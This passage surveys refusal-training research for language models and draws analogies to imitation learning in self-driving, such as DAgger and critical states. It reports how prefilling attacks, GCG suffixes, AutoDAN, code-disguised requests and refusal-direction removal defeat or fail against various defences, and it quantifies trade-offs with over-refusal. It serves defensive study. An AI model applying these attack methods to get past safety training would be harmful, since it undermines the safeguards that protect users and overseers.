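Training with disturbed activations had no effect on prefilling attacks. The model had learned to refuse without its usual mechanism, but it had seen no examples of stopping a harmful answer it had already begun. Training on harmful openings gave little protection when an attacker removed the refusal direction. GCG still worked against models trained with either method alone, but it failed almost completely against models trained with both.

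The table also shows that recovery training, which made Llama-2 more resistant to GCG suffix attacks in Qi and colleagues' work, can leave another model more vulnerable to them than before. GCG succeeded against the original Llama-3 model 24% of the time. Training on refusals raised that rate to 62%, and training with harmful openings lowered it only to 50%. Even with the combination, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B.

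The strength of the disturbance matters here as it did in DART. As Xie and colleagues raised p, GCG attacks on Llama-3 succeeded less often, but *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, became more common:

| p | GCG success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection against GCG was already present at p = 0.5. Raising p to 1 added two percentage points and made the model refuse about half of the harmless test requests. These requests were chosen to look risky, so refusal rates for harmless requests would be lower in ordinary use.

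A model trained to refuse with one refusal direction removed might come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by repeatedly finding a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, then training the model to refuse without it. In each round, they remove all the directions found so far, at every layer and token. They usually run ten rounds, with a second loss that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

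Accumulating the directions was essential. After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once made the model comply with only 1% of harmful requests. A version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round complied with 97% in the same test. It had learned several refusal directions, but they didn't work independently.

Across five models, six attacks that manipulate the request succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against the method, compared with 11.1% against recovery examples like Qi and colleagues'. Most of that gap comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the recovery examples barely helped and attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time. Without that model, the average for recovery examples would be about 4%. A rival method that searches for harmful disturbances of the activations, instead of removing known directions, averaged 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant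 difference from 1.6%.

Prefilling was again the exception. Coalson and Hong used no harmful openings in training, and the average success rate of 5- to 25-token prefills fell only from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the five models had rates of 5.5% or lower, but Llama-3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% and accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points. Xie and colleagues found almost the same failure rate in that model when they disturbed its activations but left out the harmful openings. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

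## Collecting deviations from the model's own behaviour

Developers who choose harmful openings in advance have to guess which ones will matter. They can instead let the model act until it goes wrong, then train it from there. In driving, this has fixed failures, such as braking too late, that injected deviations missed. The method requires a source of corrections for situations that no expert recorded, and it finds only the mistakes that the model makes during training.

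### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard method of this kind. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. An expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
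5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

A poor early policy can fill a round of data collection with situations that a better policy would never reach. The expert may therefore take over at random steps, with a probability that shrinks each round.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + constant

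where T is the number of steps and u is, as before, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. The error rate ε belongs to the single policy that best fits all the situations collected over the rounds. The extra cost therefore grows with T instead of T², but only if one policy can match the expert in good and bad situations alike. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have.

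Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track floating in space. A policy cloned from a human expert kept falling off, and training on more of the expert's laps didn't help because they were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right beside one.

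The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy predicted a word letter by letter and used its previous prediction as an input. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the policy's own output, so its mistakes did not compound much. A language model's own output makes up a much larger part of its input.

DAgger is difficult to use in practice mainly because it needs an expert that knows the right action wherever the learner ends up. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Road driving has no such program, and letting a half-trained policy control a real car is dangerous. An expert for refusal is easier to provide because stopping is acceptable at almost any point in a harmful answer, so the developer mostly needs a way to recognise that the answer has become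 harmful.

### When more of the learner's driving made it worse

Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, tried DAgger in CARLA, a driving simulator, with dense traffic and pedestrians. They started from 10 hours of expert driving and generated about 15 hours of the policy's own driving in each round. The policy got worse after the second round, even in the town and weather it had trained in.

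They blame the mix of data. Most of the policy's driving consisted of following a lane, which it already did well, so each round added many routine moments and few dangerous ones. They first tried keeping only *critical states*, the situations where the policy's braking differed most from the expert's, which cut the first round's data from 15 hours to about two. They chose braking because most collisions and red-light violations happened when the policy braked too little.

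Critical states alone improved driving in familiar conditions but gave erratic results in new weather. The second repair kept the training set at 10 hours. Each new critical state replaced a randomly chosen piece of the original expert driving, so the share of difficult situations grew. The table gives the percentage of trips completed after each of three rounds.

| Method | Familiar conditions | New weather |
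|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Critical states only | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Critical states, fixed-size set | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |
| The same, with steering noise in the expert data | 47, 63, 63 | 31, 48, 60 |

The last row adds the kind of steering disturbance that Codevilla and colleagues used. Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two kinds of data covering different errors. Steering noise teaches the car to correct sideways drift, while the policy's own failures mostly involve not stopping for pedestrians, vehicles and red lights. ChauffeurNet's perturbations likewise taught the car to return to its lane but did not stop it hitting a parked car.

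The repair also has limits. In a new town with new weather, the final policy completed 25% of trips, about the same as a cloned policy trained with steering noise (26%). The final policy collided much less often but ran out of time more often, partly because it waited at red lights.

How engineers pick the critical states also matters. The starting policy completed 40% of trips in new weather. Selecting states by braking error raised that figure to 57%, while selecting them by the policy's own uncertainty lowered it to 36%. Prakash and colleagues measured uncertainty by running the network 100 times with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs varied. This method can miss states where the policy has low uncertainty but still fails to brake.

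A developer who collected every answer from a refusing model would face a worse version of DAgger's problem, because nearly all the answers would already be refusals. The rare answers that turn harmful need separate treatment, and the model's own uncertainty may be a poor way to find them.

### Letting the policy drive in recorded traffic

The driver-assistance company comma.ai avoids both the dangerous test drives and the human labeller. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes two simulators that use recorded video to create scenes the policy can drive through. One estimates the distance to everything in an image and redraws the scene from the car's new position. The other is a *world model*, a network that generates the next video frame from earlier frames and the car's movements.

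The correction comes from a planning network that sees the simulated car's recent past and a second of the original video from several seconds later. It predicts how a human would drive from the car's present position to where the human driver ended up. As the policy drives in the simulator, this network labels each step, and the policy trains on the labels. Without the later video, the planning network did not steer back from bad positions either.

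Redrawn images caused the same problem NVIDIA had faced, because their distortions grew with the car's displacement and the policy used those distortions as a cue. Goff and colleagues therefore added noise to the image features that reach the policy, limiting the features to about 700 bits so that they could carry fewer such cues. They also kept the car within about four metres of its recorded position. The world model can drift too, because small errors in each generated frame feed into the next. Goff and colleagues found it essential to give the world model its own perturbation training by adding noise to earlier frames in some of its training examples.

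They compared the resulting policies with one trained only on recordings. They ran the driving tests in a third, hand-built simulator, where the policies could not benefit from the distortions of the training simulators.

| | Recordings only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled properly in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
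| Open-loop error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that failed most of the driving tests had the lowest open-loop error, much as in the ChauffeurNet and nuPlan experiments. Both simulator-trained policies then went into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, and 500 users drove with them for about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with one policy and 52% with the other. These percentages show that the policies were usable on real roads, but they don't measure safety. The learned policies controlled only the steering, while conventional software handled speed.

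In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) worked on simulated traffic. Their setting is closer to text because the policy picks each road user's next movement from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model picks a token. No expert is available to correct every car, cyclist and pedestrian, so they wanted to use the recording instead. But if the recorded car turned left and the policy turns right, steering back towards the recording makes no sense.

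The CAT-K method keeps the policy's own runs near the recording. At each step, it takes the policy's K most likely movements and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded position. The training label is the movement in the whole vocabulary that would bring the road user closest to the recorded path. With K = 1, the policy follows its own most likely movement. When K equals the size of the vocabulary, the run follows the recording as closely as it can, and the method becomes behaviour cloning.

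After this training, a model with 7 million parameters outperformed one from the same family with 102 million on a public benchmark of realistic traffic. The same method reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9% in a planner for a single car. Two earlier traffic models had used injected noise and gained little from it in ordinary tests. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues think the noise produced many situations the policy would never reach and too few that it would.

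Refusal training doesn't need the restriction to nearby states. A refusal is a valid continuation of a harmful answer no matter what the answer contains so far, so the developer can let the model write freely.

### Rewards where no demonstration exists

Waymo's researchers dealt with the missing expert by adding a reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

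expected total reward + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning, averaged over recorded human driving, and λ sets its weight. The reward is zero during normal driving and negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The policy learns from both terms in familiar situations, but only from the reward in situations missing from the human recordings.

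The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated which segments were likely to lead to a collision or near miss. On the hardest ones, the combined method had 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone also swerved more and accelerated abruptly, because the reward included nothing about how people drive.

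Lu and colleagues tested a method that trains the policy to imitate humans while it drives in simulation, without a reward. It also got much worse as the situations got harder. In dangerous traffic, then, the policy needed to learn which outcomes were bad as well as practise on its own mistakes. Bansal and colleagues had reached a similar result with their collision loss. However, the other vehicles in Lu and colleagues' simulator replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car.

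Zhang, Karkus and colleagues report that a later project extended this approach to a model that controls all the traffic in a scene. They see realism as its weak point because good driving is hard to express as a reward. Refusal has a similar problem, since a model rewarded only for harmless answers could score perfectly by refusing everything. The reward therefore also has to cover ordinary requests.

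### Language agents that go wrong halfway

DAgger has recently returned in work on *agents*, language models that carry out a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. *LLM4Cov* (2026) traces this line of work to a 2024 study of web agents, which attributed many failures to training only on an expert's runs. In most experiments the student is a small model and the expert is a stronger one, so the expert is available at any time and in any situation.

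Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the student start repairing a software bug and handed over to the teacher at a random turn within the first 30. In one run, the student searched for the bug in vain for 29 turns before the teacher found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final repair passed the tests, and trained the student only on the teacher's turns. Students trained this way solved more bugs than students of the same size trained on complete teacher runs: 14% more with 7 billion parameters and 13% more with 32 billion.

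Some runs that passed the tests contained long loops in which the student kept rereading the same files. Training on these runs severely damaged performance, so Lauffer and colleagues had to filter them out. They also gave up DAgger's guarantee, because the teacher's actions produce the situations that come after the handover.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. Either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, takes each turn. The teacher labels every turn but takes a smaller share of them as training goes on. The table shows the percentage of 466 real software problems that each student solved.

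| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's runs, scored by the teacher | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover from student to teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The turn-by-turn mixture beat training on the student's own runs by fewer than 20 problems for each student, so chance may explain part of that lead. Its lead over training on the teacher's runs is more reliable, and a second measurement supports it. Li and colleagues tracked how far the student's predictions differed from the teacher's in situations the student had produced. The difference stayed low with the mixture, whereas it first shrank and then grew again with training on the teacher's runs.

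Training on the student's runs alone was slow to start because a weak student rarely gets far enough to learn anything useful. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13% of a 100-problem subset with this method and 20% with the mixture. Refusal training can run into the same problem, because rewarding recovery teaches nothing to a model that never recovers from a harmful passage.

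### Self-ReSET: restarting from the first unsafe thought

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart in refusal training. It uses reinforcement learning in two alternating phases to train models that reason in writing before they answer.

In the collecting phase, the model answers ordinary training requests while a second model, the *stream guard*, gives every token of the reasoning a safety label. If two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the request and the reasoning up to that point in a buffer. The buffer holds up to 256 of these prefixes, and when it is full, each new prefix replaces the oldest.

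In the recovery phase, the model continues from a stored prefix 16 times. A separate judge reads each final answer and awards 1 or 0. For a harmful request, any safe answer earns 1. For a harmless request, the answer has to be safe and must not be a refusal. Each attempt then counts according to how it compares with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts recover, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successful continuations more likely. If all 16 fail or all succeed, the group provides no training signal and the algorithm omits it. Cutting at the first unsafe token helps avoid groups in which every attempt fails, because the model still has a fair chance of recovering at that point.

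The buffer lets the model learn more from rare mistakes than ordinary reinforcement learning can. If one answer in a thousand turns harmful, Self-ReSET stores it and starts 16 new attempts from it. No expert has to write the correction, because the model generates its own recoveries and the reward only confirms which ones succeed.

The training set contained 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests, all stated directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then tested three models on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Two of the models are small ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

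| Training | DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Reward, no prefixes | 70.5% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| Reward, fixed prefixes | 74.9% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The fixed prefixes come from RECAP, an earlier method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt because its code was not public. On Qwen3-8B, fixed prefixes did slightly worse than no prefixes, while Self-ReSET reduced unsafe answers from about 20% to 5%. Mathematics scores held steady, and the model still answered 96.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 98.8% before training.

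These results make a good case for the whole method, but they don't show that using the model's own mistakes was the decisive part. The original DeepSeek-Qwen-7B wrote the fixed prefixes for harmful requests, and a version of it tuned to over-refuse wrote those for harmless ones. The harmful prefixes were therefore foreign text only to the other two models. If foreign text were the main problem, fixed prefixes should have come closest to Self-ReSET on DeepSeek-Qwen-7B. Instead, the gap there was the largest, at 16 points, and on DeepSeek-Llama-8B it was under 2. Self-ReSET also cut its prefixes at the first unsafe token and kept renewing them, while the rebuilt RECAP used fixed prefixes with a standard length of 500 tokens. Any of these differences could explain the improvement. A run with Self-ReSET's own prefixes, frozen after the first round, would help to separate their effects.

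The models also recovered less often from longer stretches of unsafe reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues restarted each model from its own unsafe reasoning, cut at different lengths. Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer 88% of the time after 50 tokens and 81% after the complete reasoning. DeepSeek-Qwen-7B fell from 75% to 40%, which was still far above its 15% after training with fixed prefixes.

The hardest test used reasoning that gradually makes a harmful request look less serious. After Self-ReSET training, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B gave safe answers 23.5% of the time and DeepSeek-Llama-8B 37%. No other training method in the comparison got above 10.5%, so Self-ReSET helped, but both models still failed in most cases and are far from dependable.

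### The guard and the bill

A prefix is stored only if the guard flags it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked the guard on 2,935 pieces of reasoning from WildJailbreak, with GPT-4o as the reference. Its alarms were correct 94.2% of the time, but it missed 904 unsafe pieces. These figures imply that it missed about 35% of the unsafe pieces.

The 94.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because around 88% of the sample was unsafe and a guard that flagged everything would have been right that often. False alarms probably do limited damage, because the reward depends on the final answer, which must still be helpful when the request is harmless. Missed cases matter more, because if the guard tends to miss the same subtle reasoning that misleads the model, the buffer will lack the examples the model needs. This may be one reason for the poor scores on the hardest test, although nobody has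 checked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the guard with detectors that read the model's internal activations.

One training run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about 150 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At each step, the model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 1,024 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. Qi and colleagues' recovery training needed only 256 fixed examples and no sampling during training, so it makes sense to try that first and see which failures remain.

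### Mistakes the model no longer makes

Self-ReSET discards old prefixes because the improved model would no longer write them. This is sound in driving, since a car gains little from practising situations it never gets into. Prakash and colleagues stopped training once a round produced less than half an hour of critical states.

Discarding old prefixes is riskier for a refusing model, because an attacker can prefill harmful reasoning that the model stopped producing early in training. DAgger's original rule of keeping everything may suit refusal better, perhaps in the form of a small permanent sample of old prefixes alongside the fresh ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their models forgot how to recover from discarded prefixes.

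The model also makes fewer new mistakes to collect as training succeeds. If one answer in a thousand still turns unsafe, a full step of 1,024 attempts on ordinary requests yields about one new prefix. Developers can collect more by attacking the model during training with disguised requests, which Self-ReSET's training set did not contain, but they will get only the mistakes those attacks elicit.

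This method doesn't cover prefills from other sources. In Self-ReSET's depth test, every model restarted from its own unsafe reasoning, so the scores provide little evidence of how models handle harmful text in another model's style. Qi and colleagues' fixed openings cover some of these cases, and a developer can mix them with prefixes from the buffer. Nobody has yet published a test of this mixture for refusal, but the driving results are encouraging, since Prakash and colleagues' policy completed more trips when they combined its own failures with steering noise.

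## Writing the correction: what the model should do after a deviation

Each harmful opening in the training data needs a label showing how the model should recover, whether a developer wrote the opening in advance or collected it from the model. Self-driving engineers have found that such labels can be wrong in several ways. A language model also has more ways to correct itself than a car does, because it can apologise, change the subject or, if the surrounding software allows it, retract what it wrote.

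### How driving labels go wrong

Labels computed from geometry can require a maneuver the car can't perform, like the fitted paths that ChauffeurNet's engineers discarded because they curved too sharply. Asking a person for the correction avoids this problem, but people label poorly when they aren't in control.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), Laskey, Chuck and colleagues had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more in each of two ways. In one, the student kept steering the arm. In the other, which follows DAgger, the student watched half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained on steering alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and policies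 trained with the video labels about 40%.

The robot's own attempts also led it into awkward positions where the corrections were harder to learn, so poor labelling may not explain the whole gap. To check the labels, five of the students steered the arm again and then tried to reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. Their labels had a correlation with their original movements of 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a simulated grid world with a flexible policy, random label errors only slowed learning because they averaged out with enough data, but sixty demonstrations are probably too few for that to happen.

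Laskey and colleagues also proved that correct labels can keep a learner stuck. In their example, the robot passes three forks, and its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". Left is best, but the robot sometimes slips onto the right-hand branch, where the supervisor tells it to go right at the two remaining forks. If slips dominate the first few demonstrations, the learner starts with "always right". Every later run then adds one "left" label and two "right" labels, so the majority never changes. This takes an unlucky start and a very limited policy. A refusing model could get stuck in a similar way if its labels only made each harmful answer a little milder, since it would learn to soften the answer but never to stop giving it.

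An expert can also give correct labels that the learner can't follow. In the CARLA simulator, the expert is often a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user, while the learner has only its sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that such an expert reacts to pedestrians the learner can't see and leaves margins that are safe only for a driver who knows the other cars' exact speeds.

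The modified expert ignored road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and allowed more room for oncoming cars. Trained on the same amount of driving from this expert, the learner scored 34 out of 100 on long routes, up from 23, although the expert's score stayed at 73. On short routes the learner gained only about a point.

Part of the learner's apparent skill at recovery also came from a shortcut it had found on its own. Its input included the next point on its route, and when that point lay in another lane, the learner steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic in between. Nguyen and colleagues gave it three route points instead of one and changed how the network used them. Its score rose to 42 and most kinds of error became rarer, but it strayed from the route more often because it no longer steered sharply back.

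### Training a judge on bad driving

Perturbed paths can also train a critic instead of a driver. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model from Bosch that plans a rough path, writes a short assessment of it, and then plans a better one. The assessment marks each of six risks, such as a collision or the wrong speed, as true or false and suggests a change, such as slowing to a stop.

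The training data included about 2 million rough paths from the model itself. The engineers made another 10.9 million by altering recorded expert paths, for example by changing the speed, shifting the car sideways or steering it into a collision. A program compared each path with the expert's route and the surrounding objects to produce the assessment and the corrected path. Even paths that end in a crash are useful examples, because the critic is trained to judge the paths rather than follow them.

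The measured benefit of these perturbations is small. On 220 short simulated routes, the model succeeded 70.6% of the time without a critic, 72.3% with a critic trained without the altered paths, and 73.3% with the altered paths added. The one-point gain from the altered paths is about two routes. Yang and colleagues' theory gives a better reason to use them, because its guarantee weakens the further a rough path is from the nearest path in the critic's training data. Repeated criticism soon stopped helping. On 44 hard routes, success went from 61% to 73% after one revision, 75% after two and 70% after three.

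### Four corrections for text

Refusals are easier to label than steering. A labeller can read the whole harmful passage at leisure, and the right response doesn't depend on momentum or timing. The difficulty is choosing among several acceptable responses:

| Correction | What the model learns to produce after harmful text | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt refusal | An apology or stock refusal | The harmful text, then the refusal |
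| Change of course | A complete safe response | The harmful text, then the safe response |
| Erasure | A signal to delete, then a safe response | Only the safe response |
| Matching a teacher | The teacher's probabilities for every next token | The harmful text, then a continuation like the teacher's |

None of the studies below tests all four on the same model, so their attack success rates are not directly comparable.

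### "Sorry" at every position

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, combine an abrupt refusal with a change of course in a method called DeRTa, and test the two separately. The training loss has one term for each:

L = −E[log π(r | x, h<k)] − E[Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h<t)]

Here x is a harmful request, h a harmful answer and r a complete safe response. The first term works like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, but the cut k can fall anywhere in the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position t in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore provides one example of switching to a safe response and 300 examples of apologising. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful text.

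The safety data consisted of 3,000 harmful requests, with safe responses from GPT-3.5 and harmful ones from a Llama model that the researchers had tampered with. They added 60,000 ordinary examples. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-70B:

| Training | Request hidden in a coding task | Request reworded by another model | Chat formatting removed | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
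| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Change of course | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training the single word "sorry" protected the model far more than training the complete safe response. In the coding attack, the harmful content emerges only as the model fills in the program, and training on one cut per answer did not help. But the "sorry" term also trains many times more positions than the complete-response term. Training the complete response at many cuts in each answer would show whether the wording or the number of positions mattered.

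Saying "Sorry" is also not enough, because the model has to keep refusing afterwards, which Tian and colleagues' damaged code model often failed to do. Training on the complete safe response teaches the model to keep refusing, which may be why the two terms worked best together.

A refusal is of little use if it comes after the dangerous details, so Yuan and colleagues rescored their results under a stricter rule that counted any answer with a harmful step as a failure. The success rates barely changed, so the model was usually refusing before it gave any harmful steps. The training data were all in English, but the protection carried over to French, Spanish, German and Chinese, which suggests that the model learned more than a reaction to one word.

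After this training, the model wrongly refused 64% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 19% after ordinary refusal training. Adding 200 such requests to the training data reduced this to 18% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%.

### Taking the words back

Course-Correction (Xu and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model to correct itself after an unsafe response and, like DeRTa, leaves the unsafe text in place. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) instead teaches the model to retract the unsafe text by writing a special reset token, which is added to its vocabulary. The service then sends the user only what follows the token. The harmful text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer response.

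Training has two stages. In supervised training, the model sees the start of an unsafe answer and learns to produce the reset token followed by a safe response. To choose where to cut, a safety classifier checks random prefixes until it finds one that is already unsafe. This avoids asking the model to reset before there is any sign of harm. The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe start, a reset and a safe response rank above the complete unsafe answer.
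- A complete safe answer ranks above a safe start, a reset and an unsafe response.

Supervised training taught Llama-3-8B how to reset but made little difference, because the model reset in only 0.2% of its answers to the safety test's 1,033 requests. After DPO, it reset in about half of its answers, and unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets.

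The model then reset too often, since far fewer than half of its answers would have been unsafe. The second kind of pair may partly explain this. Its lower-ranked answer contains an unnecessary reset but also ends in unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning that the reset was unnecessary. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention a pair in which both answers end safely, but did not try it. On the safety test, the extra resets delayed the first visible word by about a second and cut useful output by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of both effects with little loss of safety. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests.

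These are the results for Llama-3-8B under attack. AutoDAN evolves long, fluent prompts, and the last attack is a version of GCG that also tries to suppress the reset token.

| Attack | Success without reset training | Success with reset training | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
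| GCG against resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Under AutoDAN, the model reset in 84.5% of its answers and still gave harmful ones 37% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the attacked answers must have been harmful despite a reset. A reset deletes the answer but leaves the request that caused it, so the model starts again with the same attack in its context. The service could solve this by sending a fixed refusal after any reset, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest. That would use the reset token only as an alarm, much like the driving critic's risk assessment.

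Erasure deals best with the harmful text written before a late refusal, but its effectiveness depends on who runs the model. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither write the reset token nor change its probability. Someone running downloaded weights can do both, and can also read the text before the reset. A hosted service that shows words as the model writes them would have to delay them or withdraw text that the user may already have read.

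Deleting everything is also wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is a problem. BSAFE, the method in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), lets the model go back to any point and replace only the problematic part. A developer can switch this off for particular safety rules or change how readily the model does it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back, so it no longer has to repeat the passage it is replacing. The same paper reports that a model trained on BSAFE's style of data did much worse than a standard model on a benchmark of general conversation. Local editing suits a stray insult in a useful answer. If the request itself is harmful, there is usually nothing worth keeping, and a full reset is simpler.

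### Learning from a copy that was not attacked

All the corrections so far give the model a particular text to produce. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, published in October, take the correction from the model's own probabilities. A model that gives in to a disguised or altered request will often refuse the plain version, so a copy that sees the plain version can act as the teacher. Each round of the method, ASD for short, works as follows:

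1. Five attack programs search for altered versions of 100 harmful requests that make the current model comply.
2. The model, now the student, writes several answers to an altered request, each up to 256 tokens long.
3. A judge selects the harmful answers.
4. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, reads the plain request and the student's answer. At every position in that answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
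5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student becomes the teacher for the next round.

The researchers left out any request that the teacher would comply with. For Llama-3-8B, they also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. They did not give the student this instruction.

At each position, the loss is the *reverse KL divergence*

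d(p, q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. Suppose the student gives 90% to a word that continues the harmful answer and 10% to one that turns towards refusal, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. It reaches zero only when the two agree. To save memory, the program stores the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and combines the rest into one group.

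The complete loss is

L = average over harmful answers of (1/R) Σₜ ρₜ · d(pₜ, qₜ) + λ · L_benign

where R is the length of the answer in tokens. The weight ρₜ, which the program keeps between 0.8 and 1.2, adjusts for changes in the student since it wrote the answer. L_benign is a benign anchor that applies the same divergence to ordinary requests, and λ is 1.

Reverse KL weights each disagreement between student and teacher by the student's probability. Training therefore mostly pushes down continuations that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. It does little to directly raise the probability of a refusal word that has almost no probability under the student. Ordinary training on a written refusal instead pushes hardest on the least likely words. This may help explain why ASD started slowly in a matched test on Llama-3-8B. After one round, at least one attack still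 worked for 98% of the test requests, compared with 51% after supervised training on the teacher's written answers. However, the supervised model also refused many more harmless requests.

The teacher has information that the student lacks, as the CARLA expert did. This usually isn't a problem, because an altered request still contains the harmful one. But if an alteration hides the harm too well, the student learns to refuse something that looks harmless. ASD's final models refuse many harmless requests, though nobody has shown that the difference in information causes this.

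### What a fixed refusal leaves open

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that training on fixed answers can leave the recovery probability completely undetermined. Let r(w) be the recovery probability after the prefix w. Averaging over the next token v gives

r(w) = Σᵥ π(v | w) · r(w + v)

so recovery depends only on the model's predictions at w and after it. Now take two models that make identical predictions everywhere except after one compliant opening w. There, one always turns to refusal and the other always carries on. If no training answer passes through w or any of its continuations, the two models have exactly the same training loss. Their refusal rates from the start of an answer differ by at most the chance of reaching w, so an ordinary test can easily miss the difference.

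Penalising a harmful reference answer doesn't specify what the model should do instead. At each position, the penalty lowers the probability of one particular next token, and the loss is the same whether that probability moves to a refusal or to a different harmful word.

Both proofs assume that a model can set its predictions after each prefix independently. Real networks can't, because they use the same weights for every prefix. Qi and colleagues' fixed examples made prefilling attacks far less successful, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned nothing about other prefixes. The proofs therefore show that a low training loss doesn't guarantee recovery, not that fixed examples fail to teach it.

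For ASD, there is a bound that ties the student to its teacher:

|r_student(w) − r_teacher(w)| ≤ √(K(w)/2)

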